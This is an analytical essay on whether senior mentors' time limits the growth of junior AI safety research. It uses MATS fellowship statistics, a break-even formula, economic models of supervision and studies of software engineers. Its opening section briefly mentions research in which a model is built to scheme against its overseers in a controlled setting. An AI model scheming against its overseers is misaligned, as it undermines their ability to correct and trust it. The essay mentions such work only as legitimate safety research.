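# Senior supervision time as the limit on what junior AI safety researchers contribute

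## What the argument says and where it comes from

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, especially that a capable system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that people use it to do great harm. Some of the work is experimental. For example, researchers build a model that schemes against its overseers in a controlled setting and study how the behaviour arises. Other work is in mathematics, forecasting or policy. The field is small, and in May 2024 MATS, a large fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, estimated that it had about 500 technical researchers. Many more people would like to join them. One of the main ways in is through fellowships like MATS, which pay newcomers to do research under guidance for a few months.

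People who run programmes for junior AI safety researchers often argue that senior researchers' time limits how many newcomers the field can use. A junior researcher is someone who still needs another person's direction or review to produce useful research, while a senior one can set a direction and judge results without guidance. Supervision includes choosing the junior, helping settle on a project, holding meetings, reading drafts and correcting mistakes. The senior could spend those hours on other things, above all their own research, and the value of that forgone work is the opportunity cost of supervision. On this argument, one more junior adds to the field only while the resulting work, including whatever the junior does once trained, is worth more than the opportunity cost. Past that point, another recruit leaves the field worse off, even if the recruit is bright and the stipend is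 low.

The same reasoning applies outside AI safety, for example when a professor decides whether to take another doctoral student. It matters more in a field with many newcomers and few people able to guide them.

### A fellow's route through MATS

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) grew out of a trial that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran in late 2021, with the researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. For the second round, SERI (2022) listed six mentors, including Hubinger. By January 2026, MATS (2026) counted more than 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since it began, and later that year it started running three fellowships annually. MATS picks its mentors first and then chooses fellows to the mentors' specifications, so the number of places depends on who is willing to supervise.

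A MATS fellow who starts in Berkeley on January 19, 2027 applied by early September 2026 with a general form, a short reasoning test and the names of two referees. She chose the Empirical track, which covers experimental work, so she then took standardised tests of research taste and technical skill before any mentor looked at her application. She then applied to particular streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interviewed applicants or set them work tests, and ranked them. MATS matched the mentors' rankings with the applicants' and sent out offers in November. MATS gives prospective fellows an estimated acceptance rate of about 4–7%.

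She will work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, she can expect at least one hour a week with her mentor and more frequent written messages. She will usually also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps the project along and keeps the mentor informed but does not set the direction. She and the mentor will spend the early weeks scoping the project. She will hand in a research plan midway and present her results at a symposium at the end. With the mentor's endorsement, she can then apply for an extension of six or twelve months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply. A mentor who accepts someone in November may therefore still be supervising them a year later.

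### What the mentor does

The weekly hour with a fellow is only the most visible part of a mentor's work, which starts well before the fellow arrives. Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), Nanda set out an unusually thorough selection process, which asked each applicant for a write-up of about twelve hours' research. About 32 applicants would go on to a five-week online phase ending in a research sprint, and about eight of those to the fellowship proper, where they work in pairs. Each pair gets an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week while it writes a paper.

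MATS's *Autumn 2026*, which lists streams largely in the mentors' own words, shows that mentors settle on projects in different ways. Some assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while others offer a shortlist and discuss it with the fellow. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at an opening session, give fellows about a week to try them out, and then assign them. Several mentors promise to comment on experiment designs and results between meetings and to reply to messages within a day. In the Anthropic stream, a primary mentor also makes the main decisions at key milestones. Mentors also limit what they take on. One biosecurity mentor writes "I will not debug code" and offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy.

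Mentors mostly give fellows judgement, which Nanda calls research taste: choosing a good problem, noticing a dead end, designing an experiment that would settle the question, thinking of other explanations for a result, and knowing when the evidence is strong enough. Nanda says these skills take a long time to acquire, because feedback on them is poor, but very little time to use. A few minutes of a senior's attention may therefore save a junior weeks, but nobody can quickly increase the supply of such supervision. The mentor needs the same judgement again at the end to review the draft paper and decide whether to back the fellow for an extension.

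### Costly, or the thing that limits the field?

A binding constraint is a scarce input whose increase would raise total output while the other inputs stay fixed. If a kitchen has one oven that bakes twelve trays an hour, and each cook can prepare six in that time, two cooks keep the oven full. Adding more cooks would not raise output, however skilled they are. With four cooks, a second oven would double output.

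Unlike the oven, a senior researcher could spend her supervision time on her own work. The analogy fits better if the head chef also bakes her own dishes in the oven. The third cook's trays can then go in if the chef takes some of hers out, and the restaurant gains only if the cook's dish is better than the one it replaces.

The argument about senior time has two versions that are easy to confuse. The weak version is that supervising each junior takes hours that senior researchers could spend on other work, and that programmes ought to count those hours. The strong version is that senior time limits the field more than anything else does, including money, applicants and posts. The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false, because supervision can take up valuable hours while something else limits the field more.

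The two versions also need different evidence. The weak version requires showing only that mentors give up something of value when they mentor. The strong version requires showing that extra senior hours would raise the field's output by more than extra funding or extra applicants would. The practical advice differs too. If only the weak version is true, a programme should be careful about whom it admits, but growing may still be worthwhile. If the strong version is true, spending on recruitment alone achieves almost nothing, because mentors cannot take the additional applicants and so the number who become mentors does not rise. In that case, the money should go towards freeing senior researchers' time or developing more senior researchers.

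### The claim from 2019 to 2025

The strong version was already circulating in early 2019, in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*, which named the winners of the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Entries had been falling and the organisers were closing the contest, so commenters discussed what might bring more people into the field. One suggested a smaller prize for anyone who had mentored a newcomer, since most people skilled enough to mentor were "desperately working against the clock". Another, identified in a later reply as Raemon, thought the shortage of mentors was real and that most people with the capacity to mentor were already doing so.

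In that later reply, the commenter went further, writing that "Senior researchers who should mentor are the most bottlenecked resource in the field". The commenter argued that paying mentors was unlikely to solve the problem, and that too strong an incentive would probably be a mistake, because mentoring competes with doing research and evaluating grants. The commenter thought it would be better to make more efficient use of the existing hours. Mentors could take on teams instead of individuals, newcomers could help one another, people from other fields could teach general research skills, and someone could write better introductory material.

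The thread contains the main elements of the argument, including opportunity cost, but it gives no figures, and one example in it complicates the argument. A researcher in the learning-theoretic agenda, one of the field's more mathematical areas, offered about four hours a week for mentoring but did not know how to reach people who might want it. If senior hours can go unused because people don't hear about them, part of the shortage is a failure to match mentors with junior researchers. One person's four hours are compatible with a general scarcity, but they count against the idea that everyone able to mentor was already fully occupied.

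Five years later, the claim had become an admissions principle at MATS. In its retrospective on the Winter 2023–24 round, for which it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, MATS explained its demanding entrance tasks by quoting its own theory of change: "We believe that our limiting constraint is mentor time." It would therefore rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. This reasoning holds if mentor time is the limit, because a weak fellow uses up scarce mentor time, while applicants are plentiful. But the premise is only a belief, and it does not fit that winter very well. MATS was also short of money for fellows, and its mentors would have taken more of them than it could fund.

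MATS has twice asked others in the field for their views. In one report for MATS, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, mainly about which kinds of researcher organisations wanted to hire. They described MATS as essentially a mentorship programme, with the most valuable work happening between fellow and mentor. They also admitted that the research phase, then ten weeks long, was too short to make a researcher from scratch, and that selecting people who were already most of the way there was more reliable. Selecting this way saves supervision time because these people need the least of it.

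The second set of interviews produced the fullest statement of the claim so far. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose their organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, think tanks, funders, government bodies, and non-profit and for-profit safety groups. Interviewees typically led a team or programme, had founded an organisation, or did its hiring. Most interviews concerned technical work, so the observations on governance rest on fewer interviews.

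Teichman found that a major bottleneck for technical organisations is the scarcity of senior people who can supervise others well. Even where there is funding, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast may exceed its capacity to supervise. These organisations therefore strongly prefer recruits who need little supervision. Interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who performs well only under close direction, which is what an employer short of supervisors most needs to know. They did not expect AI tools to reduce supervisors' workload in any simple way, because junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-generated code that experienced engineers would notice and correct, and somebody then has to rewrite it.

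*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring and training, similarly concludes that technical research has a good supply of young people but too few senior people to mentor them. Because the review summarizes what others had already written, it shows that the opinion is widespread but does little to confirm it independently.

The 2025 interviews are limited evidence for the argument. MATS warns that they yield "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Teichman did not publish a count of how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as a problem, or a ranking of it against money or jobs, which the strong version of the argument requires. Most of the interviewees hire, supervise or fund researchers, and they may well feel the shortage of their own time more keenly than other shortages. MATS also has a stake in the answer because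 it provides mentorship, though the finding is not altogether convenient for an organisation that wants to expand. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked.

Some of the larger, well-established organisations were an exception. Internal rules on headcount kept teams there from growing when, in Teichman's words, "there was clearly capacity to do so", so more senior time would not have helped.

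## When a junior's work repays the senior time it takes

A junior's output is easiest to weigh against the senior work that supervision displaces when both are measured in hours of a senior researcher's own work. Each hour of supervision displaces one hour of that work, and a junior's result is worth the number of hours a senior would have needed to reach it alone. Stipends are left out because they take up no senior time.

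### The break-even formula

Suppose a junior works H hours a week, and in each hour gets through a fraction e of what a senior would. Her weekly output is then H × e senior hours. Only a share u of it is usable, since some experiments answer the wrong question and some code is too unreliable to build on. The senior spends s hours a week on supervision. Before the work starts, the senior also spends F hours on selecting the junior and scoping the project, which comes to F/T a week over a placement of T weeks. The net weekly value of the placement, in senior hours, is therefore

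H × e × u − s − F/T

and the break-even point is the amount of supervision at which this equals zero. F should include the time that went on applicants the senior turned down. If filling one place takes fifteen hours of reading and interviewing, the place costs fifteen hours, even if the successful applicant took up only two of them.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a junior works 40 hours a week (H = 40) at a fifth of a senior's speed (e = 0.2), and that three-fifths of her work is usable (u = 0.6). She produces 4.8 senior hours' worth of work a week. Weekly supervision takes 3 senior hours (s = 3), which leaves 1.8. The placement also takes 20 one-off senior hours (F = 20). Spread over ten weeks, these come to 2 hours a week, and the net value is −0.2 hours a week. Over 36 weeks they come to about 0.56, and the net value is about +1.2. The difference comes entirely from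 the length of her stay. This placement breaks even just after eleven weeks, so a twelve-week fellowship of the kind MATS runs would gain about an hour and a half of senior time in total.

The one-off hours also explain why extensions matter. By week ten the senior has already spent them, so each further week gains the full 1.8 hours. An extension can therefore be worthwhile even if admitting the fellow was not. A mentor who took a new fellow of this kind every ten weeks would never gain time overall, while one who kept the same fellow for 36 weeks would gain about 45 hours.

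With the other inputs held fixed, each input changes the sign of the result at the following values.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even over 10 weeks | Break-even over 36 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's weekly hours (H) | 40 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Output per hour relative to a senior (e) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Usable share (u) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Weekly supervision (s) | 3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
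| One-off hours (F) | 20 | 18 | 65 |

With twelve minutes less supervision a week, the ten-week placement would break even instead of making a net loss. A mentor could log s and F but would have to guess e and u, and no guess is accurate enough to show whether so short a placement makes a net gain or a net loss. The result for the longer placement is much more robust, since the junior's output would have to fall by about a quarter before the placement made a net loss.

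All this assumes that an hour of supervision takes the place of exactly one hour of research, which is not always so. The learning-theoretic researcher who in 2019 had four hours a week to offer and nobody to mentor may have lost little by mentoring, and for someone in that position even the ten-week placement could be worthwhile. A mentor with more good applicants than time is choosing between juniors, and should compare how much each produces per senior hour. The junior in the 36-week example produces 4.8 hours' worth of work for 3.56 senior hours, or 1.35 per hour. A weaker one who produced only 2.6 hours' worth, but needed one hour of weekly supervision instead of three, would have a slightly lower net value (1.0) but produce more per senior hour, about 1.7. A mentor short of time should prefer two of the second kind to one of the first. The organisations that told MATS they wanted recruits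 who need little supervision were therefore being rational, if senior time was what they lacked.

### How much supervision to give

Supervising less lowers u, because supervision is a large part of what makes a junior's work usable. A junior whose experiment has a flaw will keep collecting worthless data until somebody notices. Cutting s from three hours to one would turn the ten-week loss of 0.2 into a gain of 1.8 only if u stayed at 0.6, so the formula doesn't show that the mentor should simply supervise less.

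Suppose that none of the junior's work is usable without supervision, and that one, two, three and four hours of supervision a week make 25%, 45%, 60% and 70% of it usable. Since H × e is 8, the usable output is worth 2, 3.6, 4.8 and 5.6 senior hours. The first hour of supervision adds 2 hours of output, the second 1.6, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.8. The senior should stop at three hours, because the fourth adds less than an hour of output. Cutting back from three hours to one would save two senior hours but lose output worth 2.8.

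In general, a mentor should add supervision until one more senior hour would raise the junior's output by only as much as that hour would yield elsewhere. This happens when H × e × u′(s) = v, where u′(s) is the rate at which the usable share rises with supervision and v is the value of the hour in its best other use. The mentor in the example should stop after the third hour if v is 1, but after the second if another junior could turn the hour into 1.5 hours' worth of work. When senior time is scarce, giving each junior less supervision can therefore be the right response, up to a point.

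A mentor can't use this rule to decide whether to admit a junior in the first place. Three hours a week is also the best amount in the ten-week example, but the placement still has a negative net value. Nor can the mentor use it to decide how many juniors should share a fixed amount of supervision, because each additional junior takes another 20 one-off hours. If a mentor has six hours a week for supervision over 36 weeks, three juniors with two hours each have a combined net value of 3.1 hours a week, compared with 2.5 for two juniors with three hours each. Over ten weeks, three juniors produce a net loss of 1.2 hours a week, compared with 0.4 for two.

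### Garicano's model of who asks whom

The numbers for supervision so far have been assumed. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano offered a way to derive them from what juniors know. He starts from the fact that matching a problem with somebody who can solve it takes effort. It would be wasteful for everyone to learn to solve everything, so production workers learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialised problem solvers.

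In the version with one layer of helpers, each worker meets one problem per unit of time. Call the worker's knowledge z and the share of problems that such a worker can solve G(z). The worker takes the remaining share, 1 − G(z), to the helper, who spends h units of time on each question whether or not she knows the answer. Then n workers together use n × h × (1 − G(z)) of the helper's time. She has one unit to give, so the number of workers she can serve is

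n = 1/(h(1 − G(z))).

If answering a question takes a helper a quarter of the time a worker spends on a problem (h = 0.25), and workers get stuck on 20% of problems, one helper can serve twenty workers. If answering takes half the time (h = 0.5) and workers get stuck on 60% of problems, she can serve about three. Harder questions that take twice as long to answer would alone cut the number from twenty to ten, and less able workers who get stuck three times as often would alone cut it to between six and seven. Research with newcomers is presumably closer to the second case, because the questions are hard to explain, the mentor often has to look at the data before answering, and juniors get stuck a lot.

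A mentor can't avoid a junior's questions by writing everything down beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which builds on the same kind of model, treats knowledge as tacit, meaning that helpers cannot give workers a plan in advance and the two must interact to find out whether the helper knows the solution. AI agents in that paper have a fixed level of knowledge and can be either workers or helpers. An AI helper that answers a junior's routine questions reduces the share that reach the mentor, but AI workers that do a junior's kind of work and need the mentor to check it compete with juniors for the mentor's time.

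In Garicano's model, workers know when they are stuck, which fits research badly. Much of what Nanda calls research taste is noticing problems that the junior has missed, and juniors can't ask about flaws they don't see. A mentor must therefore also check work that the junior has not asked about, including work that turns out to be fine. Suppose this checking takes a tenth of the time the junior spent on each problem. The number of juniors a mentor can supervise is then 1/(0.1 + h(1 − G(z))). It falls from twenty to fewer than seven in the favourable case, but only from about 3.3 to 2.5 in the unfavourable case. The need to check all work therefore removes most of the advantage of having able juniors who rarely ask for help.

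Supervision time also limits how much better tools can help. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) reaches a similar result for managers in general. In its analysis, AI reduces the routine part of the time each worker takes from a manager, but some time remains, and team size approaches a ceiling of one divided by the fraction of the manager's time that each worker still takes. If every junior unavoidably takes a tenth of a mentor's time, no software will let the mentor supervise more than ten.

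In Garicano's model, the helper does nothing but help, an arrangement few senior researchers would accept. Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, modeled managers who also have their own tasks, so answering a question takes time from other work, as it does for a mentor. They fitted the model to a Colombian government agency with 526 frontline workers and 129 managers. They estimated that the workers could handle only about 20% of their tasks alone, and that each request for help took a manager about a tenth of the time a worker needed for a task. By Garicano's formula, a manager with no other duties could have served twelve or thirteen such workers. The agency had about four workers per manager, and the estimates imply that helping them took a little over a quarter of a manager's time.

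The agency also drew lots among its frontline workers for 63 places on a 120-hour course, mostly in legal analysis, writing and the content of their jobs, which gave Espinosa and Stanton something close to an experiment. Several months later, the trained workers' average score on their weekly goals had risen from 71.9% to 78.5%, while the untrained workers' scores had hardly changed. Trained workers sent managers about 62% fewer emails, after allowing for a general decline. Managers' scores on their own separate goals rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the gains were largest for the managers whom the trained workers had emailed most. Espinosa and Stanton calculate that, even if the training accounts for only one of those points, about 45% of its benefit came through the managers' own work.

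The 45% depends on the weight of managers' tasks in the agency's output, which Espinosa and Stanton inferred from its wages and headcount. Frontline staff in a government office also follow set procedures more than researchers do, and a course can teach procedures, so the figure for AI safety would probably be different. But the same mechanism should apply. A junior who can solve more problems alone produces more and interrupts the mentor less, which gives programmes a reason to teach whatever they can without the mentor.

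### Waiting for an answer

Garicano's formula allows a helper to be busy every minute, but in practice questions arrive unevenly, and a helper with no slack keeps people waiting. In the simplest queue, where questions arrive at random and one person answers them in turn, the average time from asking a question to getting an answer is the average time spent answering divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ (utilisation) is the share of the helper's available time that questions take up. This total is twice the answering time at 50% utilisation and ten times at 90%, and at 100% the backlog grows without end.

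A mentor who sets aside four hours a week for questions between meetings can answer eight, if each takes half an hour on average. If each junior sends one question a week, the average answer arrives in a quarter of a week with four juniors, half a week with six, and a full week with seven. The seventh junior adds only half an hour to the mentor's weekly load but doubles the average delay for everyone. Delays may well be worse in research, where questions come in bursts before a deadline and may take five minutes or an afternoon. Regular meetings help because they even out the flow of questions.

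This changes the break-even sum, which treats each junior separately. A junior who is waiting either stops or continues in what may be the wrong direction, and in both cases e × u falls. Suppose each of the six existing juniors produces 4.8 hours' worth a week, as in the earlier example, and the longer delay reduces that by 5%. Together they lose 1.44 hours a week. The seventh contributes 1.2 even in a 36-week placement, so adding them leaves the group worse off, although their own break-even sum is positive.

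Espinosa and Stanton found the same effect at the agency, where workers waited about 0.21 units of time for help that took a manager about 0.1 units to give. They suggest that such congestion may be why organisations give managers other work, because a manager who spent all day answering requests would cause long delays. Some of a mentor's apparently unused capacity may also prevent delays, because the mentor can spend those hours on their own research in a quiet week and on juniors in a busy one.

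Someone less senior could answer questions first. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) examines this trade-off. Letting less skilled people handle most tasks is cheaper, but tasks that need an expert take longer to reach one if they have to pass through several layers. In Espinosa and Stanton's model, a worker whose training has made her only slightly better than her colleagues does more good by sticking to her own tasks, because she will fail to answer many of their questions and they will have to ask again higher up. Past a certain level of knowledge, her help raises total output even though her own output falls. An experienced fellow might therefore look less productive when she is saving her mentor the most time.

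### Brooks's law

Software engineers have long argued about a related problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". This is now called Brooks's law. One reason he gave is that someone already on the project must train the newcomers, which takes time in proportion to their number. The other is that people whose parts of the work fit together must coordinate in pairs, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. The project slows down when training and coordination take more labour than the newcomers supply.

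In Brooks's example, three people are expected to finish a job of twelve man-months in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine man-months of work and two months before the deadline. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress in the third month. At least seven man-months of work then remain for five people with one month to go. The team also has to divide the work again, which loses some of what it had done and lengthens testing. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

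Training time alone does not support Brooks's conclusion. The original three people would have finished their remaining nine man-months of work in three more months, at the end of month five. Five people with seven man-months left at the end of month three would finish two or three weeks sooner. For the two plans to tie, redividing the work and testing it would together have to take another three man-months, and Brooks does not estimate either.

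McConnell (1999) criticised the example on different grounds in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*. He points out that the law holds only if training newcomers takes more effort from existing staff than the newcomers contribute once they are productive. He thinks it absurd that three people could do so much in two months that a newcomer would need a month to catch up. He also argues that managers of late projects usually have far more time left than they believe, so newcomers will have time to contribute more than their training took. McConnell accepts that every project reaches a point after which adding staff does harm, but he puts that point later than Brooks does. In terms of the break-even formula, the two disagree about the size of F and the length of T.

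Brooks's point about training time applies fully to a fellowship, which starts with newcomers and has a fixed end date. His point about coordination mostly does not apply, because a fellow with her own project needs to communicate with her mentor, and perhaps a partner, but not with every other fellow. Coordination would matter much more if she joined an organisation's existing team and had to work in a codebase that five other people were changing.

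Evidence from real software projects supports part of Brooks's law. Earlier studies of software repositories had disagreed about whether developers in larger teams are more or less productive. To find out why, Gote and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, assembled what they believed was the largest curated set of GitHub projects for studying the question. They found that productivity fell as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their central analyses with four different tools and found the same with each. But total output can still rise when output per person falls. If a team grows from three people to five, output per person must drop by more than 40% before the team produces less. Such data therefore usually show that additional people bring diminishing returns, which is a weaker claim than Brooks's law.

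How fast a team grows may matter as much as its size. The *Notes and References* to Brooks's book record an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can add about 30% to its staff each year before the growth strains its informal structure. This is one engineer's rule of thumb from a different industry. A group growing at that rate would double in under three years. If the same newcomers all arrived at once, they might overwhelm the people training them.

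### Learning, uneven projects and wrong results

The break-even formula's largest omission is what a junior produces after the placement, since most programmes exist to train people. A placement that raised by one percentage point the chance of producing a senior researcher, who then worked 1,800 hours a year for five years, would be worth 90 hours, compared with a loss of two hours in the ten-week example. In trades, juniors have traditionally given something back during the training itself, by doing menial tasks in exchange for it. Garicano and Rayo observe in *Training in the Age of AI* that AI now does a growing share of those tasks, which puts this exchange at risk. In the formula, this would lower the value of the routine work a junior takes over from the senior, so whether the placement repays the senior's time would depend more on what the junior does later.

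Research projects also vary widely in value, which an average doesn't show. Over twelve weeks, the junior in the example produces 57.6 senior hours' worth of work and uses 56 senior hours. Ten juniors might reach almost the same average if nine of them produced 20 hours' worth each and the tenth produced 400. Nine of the ten mentors would then correctly say that supervision took more time than it returned, even though the programme as a whole returned slightly more than it used. When results are this uneven, a survey of typical placements is a poor guide to the total value of all placements. Dropping a failing project early also becomes more valuable, because the mentor can spend the remaining hours on another project that might turn out to be exceptional.

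Finally, because the usable share u cannot fall below zero, the calculation leaves out any harm a junior does beyond wasting her own time. Other people may believe a mistaken result and build on it for months, or a developer may rely on a faulty safety test when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose that one placement in twenty ends in a misleading result that takes other senior researchers 100 hours to discover and undo. The expected loss is five hours per placement, which eliminates the small surplus of the twelve-week example, though not the 45 hours gained over 36 weeks. This risk also strengthens the case for closer review. Under the marginal rule, the fourth weekly hour of supervision is not worth giving, because it loses a net 2.4 hours over twelve weeks. It would be worth giving if it halved the risk of such a mistake, since that would save an expected 2.5 hours.

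## What supervision takes from a senior researcher's own work

The break-even example assumed that a junior takes three hours of a senior's time each week, plus twenty hours before the work begins. MATS has come closest to measuring what supervision actually takes from senior researchers in AI safety. It has asked fellows how much time their mentors gave them, and asked mentors what else they would have done with that time.

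### Time spent talking

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 round told MATS how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0, so some fellows must have received much more time than most. Over the ten-week research phase, that comes to a median of 20 hours and a mean of 30 hours per fellow.

MATS staff had earlier given a slightly lower estimate. Reporting on the previous summer's round, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) wrote that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research with them. They also noticed that mentors fell into two groups, one spending more time with fellows than the other, so an average describes few of them well. Mentors who discussed how to implement an experiment generally spent no more time talking than those who kept to its broad direction, so attention to detail does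 not explain the difference.

Accounts from 2026 differ on how much time mentors give. A research manager at MATS described a default of one 30-minute meeting a week, in which mentor and fellow discuss only what the fellow has done and what to do next. But MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week, and several mentors offered more for summer 2026. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and sometimes for two or three. One mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, gives each fellow an hour alone and adds a two-hour group meeting. Half an hour is probably the low end of what fellows get. The 2026 figures don't show that mentors now give less time, because they cover only scheduled meetings, while the earlier fellows reported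 all communication.

Hours per fellow also differ from hours per mentor. If a mentor meets four fellows together for an hour, the fellows report four hours in total, but the mentor has spent only one. In winter 2023–24 there were 63 fellows and slightly more than 20 mentors. At a mean of three hours a week per fellow, if every conversation had been one-to-one, the average mentor would have spent eight or nine hours a week talking to fellows. Group meetings reduce this figure, so conversation probably took the average mentor less than a full working day a week.

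### Work the fellow doesn't see

These figures exclude the time a mentor spends alone on a fellow's work, such as reading a draft or looking through data before a meeting, and any time spent before the fellow arrives.

Choosing MATS fellows was a lot of work for mentors in winter 2023–24. They set applicants demanding questions and tasks, and each accepted between 2.6% and 33% of them. MATS hired an outside company to test applicants' programming, partly to save mentors time, but it could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to review applications by hand to decide whom to test. One mentor spent time picking applicants for coding interviews that never took place. Another, who knew at least one of the applicants, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to keep the choice fair and complained that this "took a lot of time" for little benefit.

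Some of this effort leads to no placement. Rocket and colleagues report that one mentor in the summer 2023 round found no applicant good enough and accepted nobody. Nanda's online phase for the following winter, which included live research sessions and lectures, took in 30 people, of whom 10 went on to the research phase. The other 20 may well have learned something, but any estimate of the time spent on the 10 who stayed has to include the hours spent teaching all 30.

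The standardised tests that MATS now gives applicants to its Empirical track should have reduced the one-off demand that selection makes on mentors' time. MATS has not published how many hours mentors spent on selection before the tests or how many they spend now.

The weekly figures also cover only the research phase. Of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, 36 went on to an extension of almost four months, when their mentors still supervised them but met them less often. Three hours a week is therefore a fair estimate of the time an average fellow spends with a mentor, but it is probably too low for all the work the mentor does as a supervisor.

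### What mentors would have done instead

MATS also asked that winter's mentors what work their mentoring displaced. For 95% of them, an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects. 74% said mentoring took time from the same projects they were pursuing outside MATS, and the other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for during the programme. The sample was small. If the same people answered both questions, the only total that fits these percentages is 19 respondents, of whom 18 gave the first answer and 14 the second.

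These answers are good evidence for the weak version of the argument, that supervision takes hours seniors could use for something else. Almost none of the mentors had time to spare, unlike the researcher who offered four unused hours a week in 2019. The survey probably understates how much senior researchers across the field would give up by supervising, because it covered only people who had agreed to mentor, and those who would give up the most are more likely to have declined.

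But the mentors were not asked how much progress they lost, so someone who gave up an hour of research a month would have answered the same way as someone who gave up a day a week. Some mentors also said they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme, in which case MATS took their time from other juniors rather than from research.

The mentors also seem to have thought supervision was worth the time it took. They wanted more fellows that winter than MATS could fund, although nearly all of them expected an extra fellow to slow their own work. MATS reasonably cites the 74% as a reason to set a high bar for admission, but the figure doesn't show that mentors were supervising too many people.

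### Engineers who sat near their teammates

A survey can't show what a mentor would have produced without fellows. Economists have come closer to an answer by studying software engineers, because a company's systems record both the code they write and their comments on other people's code. The 2026 version of *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, covers engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024.

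Before the pandemic, some teams at the retailer's headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. This often depended on whether a desk near the team was free when somebody joined. Split teams usually held even their short daily meetings by video. When the offices closed in 2020, everybody worked apart, which was a bigger change for the teams that had sat together. If sitting together matters, the gap between the two kinds of team should have narrowed then, even if the pandemic affected both in other ways. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences design.

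Emanuel and colleagues measured supervision mainly through code review. Colleagues at the retailer have to check each change to important code (a "program") before it goes live. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer has been at the firm longer than the author. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received almost two more comments per program (23.9%) than engineers on divided teams. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed. Comparing each engineer's feedback before and after the closure, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that no longer sitting with teammates reduced comments by 18.3%. The reduction was largest for newer and younger engineers.

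Comments from people outside the team showed no such change. The teams sitting together therefore probably didn't just have work that needed more discussion, since outsiders would have commented more on that work too.

Emanuel and colleagues' data on code quality began only in December 2020, so they had to use the return to the office to study it. They compared teams based entirely at headquarters with teams that had members elsewhere. An initial rule asking for two days a week in the office had little effect. After the firm raised this to three days, engineers on the headquarters teams became 2.2 percentage points less likely than the others to add files that somebody later deleted, and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a fault so serious that the firm immediately reversed the change. These problems occurred in 15% and 3.5% of programs overall, so the improvements were large, and they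 were about twice as large among newer and younger engineers.

Senior engineers, however, wrote less code. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main codebase than seniors on divided teams. After the closure, their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to the others, and the gap disappeared. It returned under the three-day rule, when engineers on headquarters teams wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month (11.7%) than those on dispersed teams. Experienced engineers accounted for the decline. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

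The size of the loss is uncertain. The drop of 0.76 programs a month is more than a third of the roughly two that engineers wrote for the main codebase, but they also worked on other code. The later data include that code and imply an average of almost eight programs a month. Engineers aged 29 or over wrote 1.4 fewer under the three-day rule, which would be a loss of about 18% if they otherwise wrote as much as the average engineer. Even this seems a lot for the change in contact that caused it. On a typical day under the three-day rule, engineers on headquarters teams had 27% of their teammates around them, compared with 13% on dispersed teams.

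The evidence was weaker in the first draft, which Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) circulated that November. Their records of feedback and output ended in 2020, so they could not check whether the effects returned when staff came back to the office, and they had no direct measure of code quality. They estimated that sitting together reduced the number of programs engineers wrote by 23%, with a smaller loss for juniors than for seniors. In the 2026 version, juniors wrote as much near their teammates as away from them while the offices were open, so the loss of output falls on experienced engineers. In the draft, juniors who sat with their teams received fewer pay rises at first and more later, but in the 2026 version their total pay was similar to that of other juniors both before and after the closures.

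### What code can show about research

The retailer's records support the opportunity-cost argument more directly than the MATS survey does, because they measure output, not people's estimates of the work they lost. Senior engineers' output rose when they moved away from their juniors and fell when they moved back. The two moves were several years apart and happened for different reasons.

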